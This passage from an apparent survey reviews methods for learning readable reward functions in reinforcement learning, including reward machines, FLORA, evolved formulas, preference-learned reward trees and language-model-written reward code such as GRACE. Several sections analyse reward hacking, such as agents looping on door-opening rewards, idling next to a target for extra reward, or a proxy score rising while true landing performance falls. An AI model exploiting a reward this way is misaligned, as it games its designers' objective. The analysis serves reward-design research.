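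An experiment in KeyCorridor helps separate the effects of structure and numbers. Agents trained with an ordinary reward machine and hand-chosen numbers had achieved nothing after 5 million steps. When Zhou and Li added counters and conditions but kept the same numbers, agents did better. Changing two of the numbers by hand improved the results further, and fitting all of them to demonstrations worked best.

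The counters deal with a difficulty in rewarding exploration. The agent has to open doors to find the key, but if every opening earns a reward, it may go on opening doors instead of looking for the key. The machine therefore rewards an opening only while

n × (?₅ − ?₈) < ?₂

where n is the number of openings so far, ?₅ is the reward for opening a door, ?₈ is the penalty for closing one and ?₂ is the reward for finding the key. With illustrative values of 0.2, −0.1 and 1, the machine rewards the first three openings. It then subtracts those rewards from the payment for finding the key. An agent that has earned 0.6 for opening three doors receives 0.4 for the key, so it can't raise its total above 1 by opening more doors.

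Changing one of these numbers also changes how many doors the machine rewards. If ?₅ rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the agent earns a reward for only one opening. The limit also affects transfer to larger mazes. Zhou and Li used a similar limit in their KeyCorridor program, and they say it can generalise if the number of doors doesn't change too much.

The 2022 paper uses a different fitting method. A neural reward function learns to distinguish the expert's trajectories from the agent's, and the sampler looks for numbers that bring the machine's rewards close to the neural ones. It does this by reducing

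Σₜ (rₜ − fₜ)²

where rₜ is the machine's reward at step t and fₜ is the neural reward. If the neural reward for a step is 0.3, a machine that gives 0.2 has a squared error of 0.01, and one that gives 0.5 has an error of 0.04. Training also pulls the neural reward towards the machine's.

The fitted machine is therefore partly a readable approximation of a neural reward. Its hand-written structure keeps out some patterns that a network could pick up by accident. If the network gives a reward for standing near a wall, the machine can't reproduce that reward unless the designer included an event for being near a wall. The machine will also leave out anything important that the designer forgot.

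This method needed only one demonstration in each of the three tasks, including ObstructedMaze, where the earlier method needed about six. In KeyCorridor, agents trained on random numbers again did badly, learning nothing useful in a larger maze. The fitted machine did well in the larger maze, although Zhou and Li say it needed about as much training there as the default reward.

Without a constraint, the method still worked in DoorKey but failed in the two harder tasks. When only the sign of each number was constrained, agents did about as well in both harder tasks as with the full constraint, and they learned faster in KeyCorridor. Zhou and Li suggest that the full constraint had ruled out some good numbers. Adding conditions to make a reward easier to trust may therefore make it less effective.

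Choosing the structure also took some trial and error. Zhou and Li wrote three machines for ObstructedMaze, and the one that did best in the two-room maze did worst in the nine-room maze. Only that machine cancelled and reassigned earlier rewards whenever the agent unlocked a door, which Zhou and Li think may have made its rewards too sparse in the larger maze. A designer who tested them only in the small maze would probably have chosen the wrong machine.

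### FLORA: learning the structure as well

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) automate more of the work in *Beyond Pixels*. In their system, FLORA, a language model writes the structure of the reward and a separate algorithm fits the numbers. FLORA learns from five video demonstrations of a robot arm doing a task such as opening a box.

FLORA first converts the video into positions. A person or an object detector identifies the relevant objects once for each kind of task, which takes about a minute. Software then tracks points on those objects in three dimensions. A symbolic function uses the points' current and starting positions to calculate how much progress the robot has made and which stage of the task it has reached.

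The search for this function alternates between code and numbers:

1. GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, divides the task into stages and labels the demonstrations.
2. A language model writes several candidate functions and suggests initial values for numbers such as distance thresholds.
3. Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier trials to choose promising values to try next, adjusts each candidate's numbers on three of the demonstrations.
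4. The system scores the candidates using all five demonstrations.
5. The language model sees the best candidates, their scores and graphs of their progress estimates, and writes improved versions.

The score for each trajectory is

λ₁ C_stage + λ₂ C_prog + λ₃ C_pbrs

where the λ (lambda) values are weights. C_stage is the proportion of moments at which the function identifies the labelled stage. C_prog measures how consistently the progress estimate rises over time, and C_pbrs is the proportion of steps on which the resulting reward is not negative. The stage labels came from GPT-4.1 and were right about 85% of the time.

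Unlike Zhou and Li's methods, FLORA doesn't train an agent while it fits the reward, so it can't learn from an agent's mistakes. It relies on the form of the reward to prevent loops. The robot receives potential-based rewards for changes in progress and bonuses for reaching milestones. FLORA includes the milestones because a robot that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment ends with about as little progress as one that never picked it up. It records the highest milestone reached, so the robot that dropped the object keeps credit for lifting it.

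Xu and colleagues prove that these additions leave the best policies unchanged, so they create no incentives beyond those of the original success signal. The paper says this eliminates reward hacking "by construction", but the proof does not rule out exploiting errors in that signal. In the experiments with a real robot, the signal in the success-only comparison came from a classifier. If such a classifier mistook a half-open box for an open one, FLORA's additions would preserve the incentive to leave the box half open.

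The practical results are strong. The table shows the number of successful attempts out of 20 on a real robot arm. ReWiND is a neural reward model trained on a large robot dataset and the same five demonstrations.

| Task and training time | Reward for success only | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a box, 20 minutes | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Insert a peg, 20 minutes | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Unscrew a bulb, 60 minutes | 0 | 0 | 9 |

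ReWiND reached 20 out of 20 on the first two tasks after 40 minutes. FLORA's advantage was larger in new situations. Xu and colleagues reused FLORA's box-opening reward after moving the box, changing the camera angle or substituting a different box, and trained a new policy for 30 minutes each time. The robot succeeded on 15 to 20 of 20 attempts with FLORA and 0 to 10 with ReWiND.

To test what the symbolic form contributes, Xu and colleagues also replaced the symbolic function with a neural network that received the same tracked positions and was trained on the same objective. They scored each reward on how well it tracked progress in successful trajectories and how well it ranked successful, partly successful and random ones, with 1 as a perfect score.

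| Test | Symbolic function | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking progress in familiar positions | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Ranking trajectories in familiar positions | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Tracking progress in new positions | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Ranking trajectories in new positions | 0.57 | 0.52 |

The neural network was better at recognising progress when the robot succeeded but worse at recognising failure, which it hadn't been trained on. This is good evidence that a symbolic form can help a reward generalise from a few successful examples, although its ranking advantage was small in new positions. The result doesn't show whether people understood the symbolic function, which would have scored the same if nobody had read it. Xu and colleagues didn't test readers either. A person who writes a sketch at least knows what it is meant to do, but FLORA's users have to work that out from code written by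 a language model.

The quality and coverage of the demonstrations also matter. In tests on a simulated lever, FLORA still performed well when three of the five demonstrations were clumsy. When all five were clumsy, its ranking score in new positions fell from 0.92 to 0.13. When the demonstrations covered only an eighth of the possible starting positions, the score fell to 0.17. In familiar positions, the reward still scored 0.75 and 0.89 respectively, so a designer who checked it only there could easily miss the problem.

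FLORA also assumes that a robot never has to undo progress. If a peg jams halfway into a hole, the robot may need to pull it out and try a different angle, but the reward is negative while it does so. Xu and colleagues prove that this penalty doesn't change the best policy, because the robot recovers the lost reward when it inserts the peg properly. But a partly trained robot may learn to avoid the initial loss and never discover that it can recover it. If every demonstration attaches a table's legs in the same order, the learned reward may also discourage other orders that work just as well.

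## Learning the whole formula or rule tree from data

Zhou and Li's rewards are readable mainly because a person wrote their structure. Other researchers have an algorithm choose both the structure and the numbers. The algorithm tries many candidates and keeps those that best fit evidence such as an agent's score, an expert's demonstrations or people's choices between pairs of trajectories. The designer doesn't have to decide beforehand which rules matter, but the reader has to work out what each part of the finished reward does, because nobody put it there for a purpose.

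### Evolving formulas

Sheikh, Khadka and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, find rewards by imitating evolution. Each candidate in their system, LISR, is a small tree of operations that turns the numbers the agent observes into a reward. The search can choose from 17 operations, including addition, cosine, maximum and an if-then-else gate. It repeats four steps:

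1. Each tree has its own agent, which trains on the rewards from that tree.
2. Each agent plays a complete episode, and the algorithm adds up the environment's own rewards to get a score.
3. The algorithm favours the trees whose agents scored highest.
4. It makes new trees by swapping branches between two of these or by replacing a branch with a random one.

A second group of agents evolves without symbolic rewards. The algorithm makes random changes to their neural networks and keeps the networks that score well. All the agents record their experience in a shared store, and the agents with trees learn from it. The algorithm returns the best agent from either group.

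Sheikh and colleagues compared the full system with each group alone and with Curiosity, which uses neural networks to generate an extra reward for exploring. On three simulated robot tasks (HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper), the full system did best by a wide margin. On a fourth, Swimmer, evolution without symbolic rewards solved the task slightly sooner. The agents with trees alone didn't learn any of the four tasks well, and Curiosity generally did even worse.

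They also ran tests on four games: LunarLander, Amidar, PixelCopter and Catcher. The full system did best in the first three and tied with Curiosity for best in Catcher. The agents with trees did much better alone here than on the robot tasks. According to the paper's text, they reached the maximum score in PixelCopter and Catcher, and according to a figure caption, they solved the other two games. In a football simulator, the full system learned to score in front of an empty goal. With three attackers facing a defender and a goalkeeper, it did worse than IMPALA, an established algorithm that received more frequent rewards.

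These results show that the agents with trees improved the system, but not that the symbolic form was the reason. Those agents also learned from the shared experience by gradient descent, which the other group did not. A fairer test would compare the trees with small neural rewards evolved in the same way. The search also took 150 million frames for each robot task, and Sheikh and colleagues acknowledge that established methods need less experience.

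The method also assumes that the environment already provides a score worth maximising. The evolved formula helps train the agent to maximise that score, so an engineer can read the formula to learn what the agent trained on, but not whether the score was the right objective.

### What the PixelCopter formula computes

Sheikh and colleagues print, as code, one of the evolved rewards for PixelCopter, where the agent flies a helicopter through a tunnel and avoids blocks. Its inputs are seven numbers, s₀ to s₆, that describe positions, distances and speed, and the agent's action, s₇. They count 22 operations in it, compared with 5,634 parameters in Curiosity's three neural networks.

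Sheikh and colleagues write that they "cannot claim that the discovered reward functions are *interpretable*", only that they are relatively easy to parse. They describe this one as appearing to rely on trigonometric transformations of positions. Working through the code leads to a different conclusion. Its last two lines are equivalent to

reward = min(s₇ ÷ 10, z)

where z is 1 if two intermediate results, x₁ and x₂, are equal, and 0 otherwise. The rest of the code calculates x₁ and x₂.

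- x₁ is minus an absolute value, so it is never above 0.
- x₂ is either s₇², which is never below 0, or a tenth of the largest number in a list. That list includes 1, so the second option is at least 0.1.
- x₁ and x₂ can therefore be equal only if both are 0, which requires s₇ to be 0.
- In that case the reward is min(0, 1) = 0, which is the same as it would be if z were 0.

The function therefore simplifies to min(s₇ ÷ 10, 0), so the positions, cosines and tangents never affect the result. If the game numbers its two actions 0 and 1, the reward is always 0 and the agent can't learn anything from it. The paper doesn't give the numbering, and the printed example may contain a mistake or come from a tree that contributed little to the final agent.

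This example shows one advantage of symbolic rewards, because four lines of reasoning establish what the function does for every possible input. Nobody could do that by hand for a network with 5,634 parameters. But the number of operations gave little idea of how the function behaved, and its developers seem to have misjudged its behavior. Sheikh and colleagues limit the depth of the trees, but their search does not penalize operations that have no effect. Algebra software could remove many of these operations before anyone reads the result.

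### Training a network to write formulas

In *Interpretable Imitation Learning with Symbolic Rewards*, Bougie, Onishi and Tsuruoka (2023) learn formulas from expert data rather than from a score. In their survey, Yu and colleagues classify this method as inverse reinforcement learning and note that it arranges the reward as a hierarchy to cope with large numbers of states and actions.

A recurrent neural network generates each formula one symbol at a time. To write x₁ + cos x₂, for example, it could output "+", "x₁", "cos" and "x₂" in turn. At each step, it assigns a probability to every symbol that could come next. The network is as opaque as any other, but the agent trains only on the formula the network generates.

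Bougie and colleagues train the network with a risk-seeking policy gradient, a technique from *Deep symbolic regression* (2019). The standard approach would maximise the average score of the formulas the network writes:

J_std = E[R(f)]

Here f is a formula and R(f) is a score for how well it does its job. But an engineer needs only one good formula and can discard the rest. The risk-seeking version therefore maximises the average among the best ones:

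J_risk = E[R(f) | R(f) ≥ R_ε]

where R_ε is the score that only the best fraction ε (epsilon) of formulas reach. Suppose one network always writes formulas that score 0.5. Another writes formulas that score 0.1 on 95% of its attempts and 0.9 on the other 5%. The first has the higher average, 0.5 to 0.14. With ε set at 5%, however, the second wins by 0.9 to 0.5.

*A machine learning framework for uncovering stochastic nonlinear dynamics from noisy data* (2026) uses the same technique to find equations for physical systems, and gives the update as

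∇J ≈ average over the best formulas of (R(f) − R̄) × ∇log π(f)

where π(f) is the network's probability of writing f and R̄ is the average score of the best formulas. If the network writes 100 formulas and the top five score 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.75, then R̄ is 0.82. The update raises the probability of the first two and lowers that of the other three. The remaining 95 have no effect.

This makes the search more ambitious, but also more likely to select formulas that scored well by luck. If 100 formulas were equally good and their scores differed only through random error, the top five would average about two standard deviations above the true value. An engineer should score the winning formula again on data that the search hasn't used.

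Bougie and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and on a simulated chemical plant. They claim that people can parse, verify and edit the learned reward. Deleting a term from a formula is easy, but knowing which term to delete requires an idea of what each one is for. If a plant's reward multiplied a temperature by a flow rate, an operator might understand both quantities but not why the reward includes their product.

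### Building a reward tree from comparisons

A decision tree is easier to follow than a formula with nested functions. The reader answers a series of questions, such as "is the altitude below 50?", until they reach a leaf, which gives the reward. Bewley and Lecue (2022) learn such trees from human preferences in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*. A person watches two trajectories side by side and picks the better one. People often find this easier than giving a score, and they don't have to be able to do the task themselves.

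Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, refined the method, which has four stages. The first estimates a return for each trajectory from the comparisons. If trajectories i and j have estimated returns gᵢ and gⱼ, the model assumes that the person will prefer j with probability

P(j preferred to i) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(gᵢ − gⱼ))

If j's return is 2 higher, for instance, the person should prefer it 88% of the time. The algorithm finds the returns that make the recorded choices most likely.

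The second stage divides each return among individual steps. The reward for leaf l is

r_l = Σᵢ (gᵢ ÷ Tᵢ) × (nᵢₗ ÷ Σⱼ nⱼₗ)

where Tᵢ is the number of steps in trajectory i and nᵢₗ is the number of those steps that fall in leaf l. In other words, the algorithm spreads each trajectory's return evenly over its steps and then takes the average of all the steps in the leaf.

Suppose three runs of 10 steps each have estimated returns of 10, 4 and 1, so their steps are worth 1, 0.4 and 0.1 respectively. The tree has one leaf for steps within two metres of the goal and another for all the rest.

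| | Run 1 (1 per step) | Run 2 (0.4 per step) | Run 3 (0.1 per step) | Leaf reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps near the goal | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Steps elsewhere | 4 | 8 | 10 | 0.37 |

The third stage grows the tree. The algorithm tries splitting every leaf on every feature, at every threshold that would separate some of the recorded steps, and makes the best split it finds. Bewley and Lecue originally chose the split that left the steps in each leaf with the most similar values. The later version chooses the split that results in the fewest wrongly predicted comparisons. Growth stops when no single split helps or the tree reaches a size limit, which was 100 leaves in the later experiments.

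The last stage prunes the tree by removing rules one at a time. It keeps the version with the lowest value of

errors + α × number of leaves

where α (alpha) sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for a smaller tree. This is where the method makes the reward short enough to read.

People still choose the features. In the later experiments, engineers familiar with aircraft simulation defined 30 of them, including altitude, roll angle and distance to another aircraft. The tree can combine these in any way, but it can't use anything the engineers left out.

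The method also assumes that people judge a trajectory by rating every step and adding up the ratings. Bewley and Lecue doubt that people think this way. A person may give credit for something the agent nearly did, or pay most attention to the end of a video. Bewley and Lecue let the videos repeat and set no time limit to reduce this bias toward the ending.

### Trees with soft branches

*Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023), by Kalra and Brown, concerns trees that gradient descent can train directly. A differentiable tree has soft branches, which means it gives each branch a weight and uses the weights to average the leaves' rewards. Gradient descent can't train ordinary trees directly because their rewards jump at each threshold, as they do at the "if" statements in Zhou and Li's programs.

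Suppose a soft rule tests whether an aircraft is above an altitude of 50, with a reward of 2 if it is and −10 if it isn't. At an altitude of 52, the rule might give the first branch a weight of 0.88 and the second 0.12, so the reward is 0.56. Someone reading the tree would probably expect 2. A designer can make the reward match that reading by always using the branch with more weight, but it will then differ from the reward that gradient descent fitted.

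*Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) gives another reason to avoid gradient methods. These methods usually produce trees that test a combination of several features at each branch, which is much harder to interpret when there are many features.

### How well agents learn from trees

Bewley and Lecue tested their method on four tasks: balancing a pendulum, landing a spacecraft (LunarLander), driving a small car to a goal (RoboCar) and crossing a maze to reach food without touching lava (FoodLava). They fitted each tree to 600 to 620 comparisons, or about an hour of a person's time.

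At first, a program that could consult the original hand-written reward made the comparisons. Agents trained on the resulting trees performed as well as agents trained on that reward in the pendulum and car tasks, and slightly worse in the spacecraft and maze tasks. Next, 62 people made the comparisons in a survey. Trees learned from their answers worked nearly as well as before for the pendulum and the spacecraft, but failed for the car and the maze. The participants had ranked the tasks by how hard it was to give feedback, and this ranking predicted which ones would fail.

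That study didn't include a neural reward for comparison. The two later papers do, and both use the same set of experiments on a simulated fast jet. The agent must turn and join the straight path of another aircraft in Follow, pursue an erratically moving aircraft in Chase, and approach a runway in Land. Each reward was learned from 1,000 comparisons among 200 trajectories.

Bewley and colleagues generated the preferences from a formula they wrote for each task, rather than collecting them from pilots. They scored each learned reward by how far an agent using it fell short of an agent trained directly on the formula. The score is scaled so that 0 means the two agents did equally well and 1 means the agent using the learned reward did no better than a random policy. The table gives the median of 10 runs.

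| Task | Neural reward | Tree, newer splitting rule | Tree, original splitting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

The neural rewards were better on every task, though the newer trees came close on Chase and Land. The negative result means agents trained on the neural reward did slightly better than agents trained on the true formula. Bewley and colleagues suggest that a learned reward may sometimes guide training more smoothly.

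The gap was largest on Follow, where the true formula was a weighted sum. A tree gives the same reward everywhere within a leaf, so it can only approximate a steady slope with a series of flat steps. Bewley and colleagues suspect that trees do relatively better when the true reward is more complicated, but they say this needs more experiments.

The trees had about 20 leaves, few enough for someone to read them all. Performance didn't fall much with only a quarter of the comparisons, and on all three tasks about 20% of the comparisons could be wrong before results got significantly worse. This is encouraging for the use of human feedback, though real pilots' errors might be less random than simulated ones.

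### Faults that people found by reading trees

Bewley and his co-authors describe several cases where the tree explained why a reward was wrong.

| Task and source of comparisons | What the tree rewarded | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCar, 62 people | Staying in a narrow corridor, and facing away from the goal | Sometimes drove straight ahead with the goal behind it |
| FoodLava, 62 people | Being anywhere in the top third of the maze | Crossed most of the maze but didn't go on to the food |
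| FoodLava, program | An area that extended below the food | Sometimes stopped just short of the food |
| FoodLava, one person | An area larger than the food | Sometimes stopped short of the food |
| LunarLander, one person | Being close to the ground at any speed | Came down too fast and crashed |
| Chase, program | Being far from the other aircraft, in one rarely used leaf | Performed well overall |

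The RoboCar case shows how the tree helps. The car always started facing right, while the goal could be anywhere. Goals on the right were easier to reach, so in most of the successful trajectories in the data, the car drove straight ahead. The tree learned to penalise leaving a corridor between −1.64 and 1.68 on the vertical axis, because successful cars rarely left it. Near the end of training, Bewley and Lecue compared two episodes that both ranked in the top 10% according to the learned reward. In one, the car reached the goal. In the other, it ignored a goal behind it. The tree showed which leaf had produced the high reward in each episode.

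Bewley and Lecue call this causal confusion, meaning that the algorithm treats something that merely accompanies success as a cause of it. The top third of the maze earned a high reward for the same reason, since most trajectories that got that far also reached the food and the algorithm spread the credit over all their steps.

The Chase tree had 17 leaves. Bewley and colleagues compared the best one with the formula that had generated the preferences:

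R = −(|distance − 20| + 10 × aiming error + 5 × roll + 100 if altitude is below 50)

The tree had learned the altitude limit almost exactly, and the agent broke it in only 8 of 500 flights. But the lowest distance in any of its rules was 43.3, so it had not learned that 20 was ideal. It also used features that aren't in the formula, such as closing speed. One leaf gave a high reward for being more than 73 from the other aircraft. That leaf contained a single step, which got undeserved credit because it came from the eighth best of the 200 trajectories.

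A tree also lets the reader trace a reward back to the evidence for it. The leaf for flying too low in Chase contained 30 steps from four trajectories. Bewley and colleagues found 49 comparisons between a trajectory that entered this leaf and one that stayed out of it but entered the neighbouring leaf for higher altitudes. All 49 favoured the second. An engineer who doubted the penalty could judge whether those comparisons justified it.

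These cases are the best evidence so far that a symbolic form helps people find mistakes in a learned reward, but that evidence is weaker than it first appears. In the RoboCar case, Bewley and Lecue already knew that the agent was misbehaving and read the tree to find out why. In Chase, they had the correct formula to compare with the tree. Without it, a reader would need to know how far behind a target a jet should fly to judge the tree. The readers had also designed the method. FoodLava has only two position features, so they could draw its whole reward as coloured rectangles on a map.

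The Chase case also shows that faults in a reward need not lead to faults in behaviour. Despite its mistakes, this tree produced an agent that did slightly better than one trained on the true formula. Penalising a positive closing speed, for instance, discourages the jet from falling behind, which may help it learn. Removing every rule that didn't match the formula might have made training worse.

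### Examining a neural reward instead

Researchers can also study a neural reward after training it. Saliency methods estimate how strongly each part of the input, such as each pixel of an image, affects the output. Michaud, Gleave and Russell applied such methods to neural rewards in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020). Bewley and colleagues class this work as counterfactual probing, which means changing an input and observing how the reward responds.

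A saliency method applied to Chase might show that altitude strongly affects the reward at an altitude of 51. An engineer could then lower the altitude to 49 and see the reward fall. This would be useful but describe only that situation. The network might respond differently to the same altitude when the aircraft was rolling or far from its target. With 30 features and only ten values for each, there are 10³⁰ combinations to try.

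The Chase tree has 17 leaves, which together cover every combination. Its rules can also explain a flight step by step. In one trajectory, the reward rose over the first 16 steps as the jet approached its target, then dropped sharply when the jet fell below the altitude limit. Bewley and colleagues turned this into a few lines of text showing which rules applied at each step. They know of no method that could extract such a compact explanation from a neural network.

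Saliency methods have an advantage when the input is an image. A tree needs features with clear meanings, and a rule such as "is pixel 3,041 brighter than 0.6?" is explicit but would be almost no help to a designer. Neural detectors could supply better features, but the designer would then have to check the detectors too. Saliency methods also leave the reward unchanged, so they avoid the drop in performance that trees had in all three flight tasks.

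### Why many rewards fit the same data

A learned reward may not match the expert's intent even if it is short, easy to read and consistent with all the data. Zhou and Li's observation that infinitely many rewards can explain the same behaviour applies to comparisons as well as demonstrations.

A reward that is always 0 is consistent with any demonstration, because it makes every policy optimal. Algorithms avoid it by adding requirements, such as making the expert's behaviour more likely than the alternatives. These requirements rule out some rewards but leave many others. For example, potential-based shaping changes the reward for individual steps without changing which policies are best.

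Comparisons rule out the always-zero reward, since it can't explain why a person preferred one trajectory to another. But they reveal only differences in total return. In Bewley and Lecue's model, the predicted preference between trajectories i and j depends on

r · (nᵢ − nⱼ)

where r lists the reward for each kind of step and nᵢ lists how many steps of each kind trajectory i contains. If an algorithm changes the rewards by amounts d, and d · (nᵢ − nⱼ) is 0 for every pair that people compared, all the predictions stay the same.

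Suppose every DoorKey run in the data either unlocked the door and reached the green tile or did neither, and people always preferred the runs that did both. The table shows three rewards that explain these choices equally well if we ignore discounting and the other events.

| Reward | Unlocks the door and reaches the tile | Does neither | Unlocks the door and stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for unlocking, 10 for the tile | 13 | 0 | 3 |
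| 13 for unlocking | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 20 for unlocking, −7 for the tile | 13 | 0 | 20 |

The rewards disagree only about the last column, which describes behaviour that nobody has compared. An agent trained on the second reward has no reason to continue after opening the door, and one trained on the third has a reason to stop. Neither rerunning the search on the same data nor collecting more comparisons of the same kinds would resolve the disagreement.

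The second reward is also the shortest. A pruning algorithm would choose it over the first, because a separate rule for the tile adds a leaf without correcting any predictions. Preferring small trees makes a reward readable, but it can also remove the part that mattered to the expert. Larger models have problems too. Bewley and colleagues cite work by Tien and co-workers, who found that larger models were more prone to causal confusion, since they have more room to include irrelevant features. A reader therefore can't judge from a reward's length whether it matches the expert's objective.

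The flight experiments show signs of the same problem. On Follow and Land, the newer trees predicted the direction of the preferences more accurately than the neural rewards did, yet agents trained on the trees performed worse. Bewley and colleagues also found that a learned reward's accuracy in ranking whole trajectories didn't always match its accuracy on single steps.

The candidates can be distinguished using data on behaviour that they score differently. In DoorKey, a single comparison between a run that stops after unlocking the door and one that reaches the tile would rule out the second and third rewards. The designer may not think to ask for this comparison, but an agent trained on either of those rewards will probably produce a run that stops after unlocking the door, and a person can then compare it with a better one.

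Bewley and Lecue's experiments with one person giving feedback during training support this approach. In the first LunarLander run, they stopped updating the reward after 100 trajectories. The agent's score on the learned reward kept rising while its true performance fell. In the second run, they spread the same number of comparisons over more of the training, so the person could respond to the agent's new habits. The tree learned to penalise descending faster than 0.55, and the agent slowed down near the ground and landed softly. A second run in the maze also worked, because the area with the highest reward shrank until it no longer extended beyond the food.

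## Having a language model write the reward code

Some systems have a language model write the whole reward as ordinary code, unlike FLORA, where a separate algorithm fitted the numbers. Two early examples appeared in 2023. Text2Reward turns a written task description into a reward program. Eureka adds a loop in which an agent trains on the code and the language model uses the results to improve it.

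Researchers disagree about how readable this code is. In *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call generated reward programs relatively interpretable and easy to modify. In *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, Memery and Subr (2026) write that Eureka learns useful rewards but lacks interpretability.

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026) point out in *GRACE* that Eureka also needs the true reward to evaluate the code it writes. Eureka can therefore help an agent pursue an objective that engineers have already defined, but it can't help them define one. Their system, GRACE, developed at Apple, works from demonstrations instead.

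### Evolving code from demonstrations

GRACE searches for a Python function that gives high rewards to an expert's states and low rewards to other states:

1. A language model studies expert trajectories and writes a first set of reward functions.
2. The system scores each function on expert states and on negative states, which initially come from an agent acting at random.
3. The language model receives the code of a high-scoring function, some states that the function misjudged and the rewards it gave them. It then rewrites the code to correct the errors.
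4. The system keeps the best functions and repeats the previous step, for up to 100 generations.
5. An agent trains on the best function. Its trajectories join the negative examples, and the search resumes.

The score, or fitness, of a reward function r is

f(r) = E[log D(expert state)] + E[log(1 − D(negative state))]

where E means an average and D is the estimated probability that a state came from the expert:

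D = exp(r) ÷ (exp(r) + π)

Here π is the probability that the current policy gives to the action. With π = 0.5, a reward of 2 makes D about 0.94. The resulting penalty is small if the state came from the expert (log 0.94 is about −0.07) but much larger if the state was negative (log 0.06 is about −2.8).

The last step could expose behaviour like the key loop, because an agent that found a loop would add examples of it to the negative data. But Sapora and colleagues used this step only for simulated robots in MuJoCo. In their other two sets of tasks, the search used no data on how an agent trained on the reward would behave.

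### Results in mazes and on simulated robots

BabyAI is a set of grid tasks with written instructions, such as "go to the red ball". Sapora and colleagues used 20 levels, including three new ones that the language model couldn't have seen in public code. With eight expert trajectories per task, the evolved rewards perfectly separated expert states from negative states on data kept out of the search. The table shows the trained agents' success rates on some of the levels. GAIL, the neural method Zhou and Li also used for comparison, had 2,000 demonstrations per task.

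| Task | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball, with other objects present | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open the door in a given location | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Several tasks with one shared reward | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Open the door that matches the key | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

GRACE did well with very few demonstrations, though it had an easier input than GAIL. Its code read an array listing the type and colour of every object, whereas GAIL's network had to learn from images.

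On the MuJoCo robots, agents trained on GRACE's rewards came fairly close to those trained on the true reward. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the average return was 2,143 with GRACE's reward and 2,212 with the true reward. For the more complicated Humanoid, it was 5,809 with GRACE's reward and 6,455 with the true reward, and GAIL with 200 demonstrations did better than GRACE, at 6,521. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model had trouble interpreting Humanoid's long lists of numbers.

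### Perfect classification can hide a bad reward

The matching-door task shows the limits of the fitness score. The room contains a key and several doors, and the agent must open the door that matches the key's colour. GRACE's reward classified the recorded states perfectly, but agents trained on it succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for agents trained only on the true reward for success.

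Sapora and colleagues don't explain the gap or print this reward. The reward may have been correct but hard to learn from, or the negative data may have contained few or no states with the wrong door open. In the second case, "some door is open" would classify the data as well as the correct rule, and an agent trained on that reward would open whichever door was easiest to reach.

The GRACE paper describes similar errors elsewhere. In a task where the agent had to open two doors in order, GRACE often proposed rewards that ignored the order. In a task of moving two balls to different rooms, it sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping both balls without checking where they landed. The paper reports that a relevant negative example easily fixes such errors, but somebody first has to realise which example is missing.

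A reward can classify every state correctly and still encourage the wrong behaviour, because fitness is computed one state at a time while an agent maximises the sum of its rewards. One of the printed BabyAI rewards gives 100 when the target object is directly in front of the agent and 1 ÷ (1 + d) otherwise, where d is the distance to the target in tiles. Success always earns far more than any other state, so the classification is perfect. But an agent standing next to the target and facing away earns 0.5 at every step. With the paper's limit of 100 steps and discount factor of 0.999, an agent that starts there, looks away for 99 steps and then turns round has a return of about 138, compared with 100 if it turns round immediately and ends the task.

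The experiments measured only the final success rate, so this agent would count as a success, as would the DoorKey agent that loops until time is nearly up. Potential-based shaping would remove the incentive to wait.

The negative examples in the Android experiment were even easier to distinguish from the positive ones. The positive examples showed people setting a timer or using a stopwatch in the Clock app, while the negative ones came from other apps, such as Calendar and Settings. A reward that only checked whether the Clock app was open could separate the two groups. The language model could also reject expert states as unnecessary, which may have added some negative examples from inside the Clock app, but this depended on the model's own interpretation of the task. A perfect fitness score on this data is therefore weak evidence that the reward can recognise a correctly set timer. Sapora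 and colleagues also trained agents on such rewards, but they report the results only as a learning curve averaged over three tasks.

### What the printed code does

The timer reward in the appendix checks the time, which the negative examples did not require. It gives 0.2 for opening the Timer tab, up to 0.7 for correct leading digits, and 100 once all the digits match. According to a comment beside the last rule, the code counts matching digits as success "even if not started yet".

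The benchmark task's name, ClockTimerEntry, suggests that entering the time is enough, but someone boiling an egg would consider an unstarted timer a failure. A reader can check in the code whether the reward requires starting the timer, and ask the designer whether it should. This would be much harder with a neural reward.

However, the program is about 220 lines long, and most of it interprets text. If the instruction is "set a timer for 1 hour 5 min", the code sets the goal to one hour, because it recognises the abbreviation "min" only when it has found no other unit. An agent that set the timer for one hour would receive the full 100. The program also defines a function that checks whether the timer is running, but never calls it.

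The Hopper reward is only about 35 lines long and harder to understand. It refers to its inputs by number, so an engineer has to look up what `state[5]` measures before deciding whether to reward it. Its comments are also misleading. One describes a "strong bonus" for negative values of the first input, x, but the three lines that use x add up to:

- −2.5 × |x| when x is negative
- −2 × |x| when x is positive

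A value of −1 therefore contributes −2.5 and a value of 1 contributes −2, so the code penalises negative values more heavily. The comment describes the opposite, which an engineer could discover by running the function on two numbers.

Sapora and colleagues describe GRACE's rewards as "inherently interpretable and verifiable", but they didn't ask anyone to read the code and predict an agent's behaviour or find a fault.

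### Reward machines with a second model as critic

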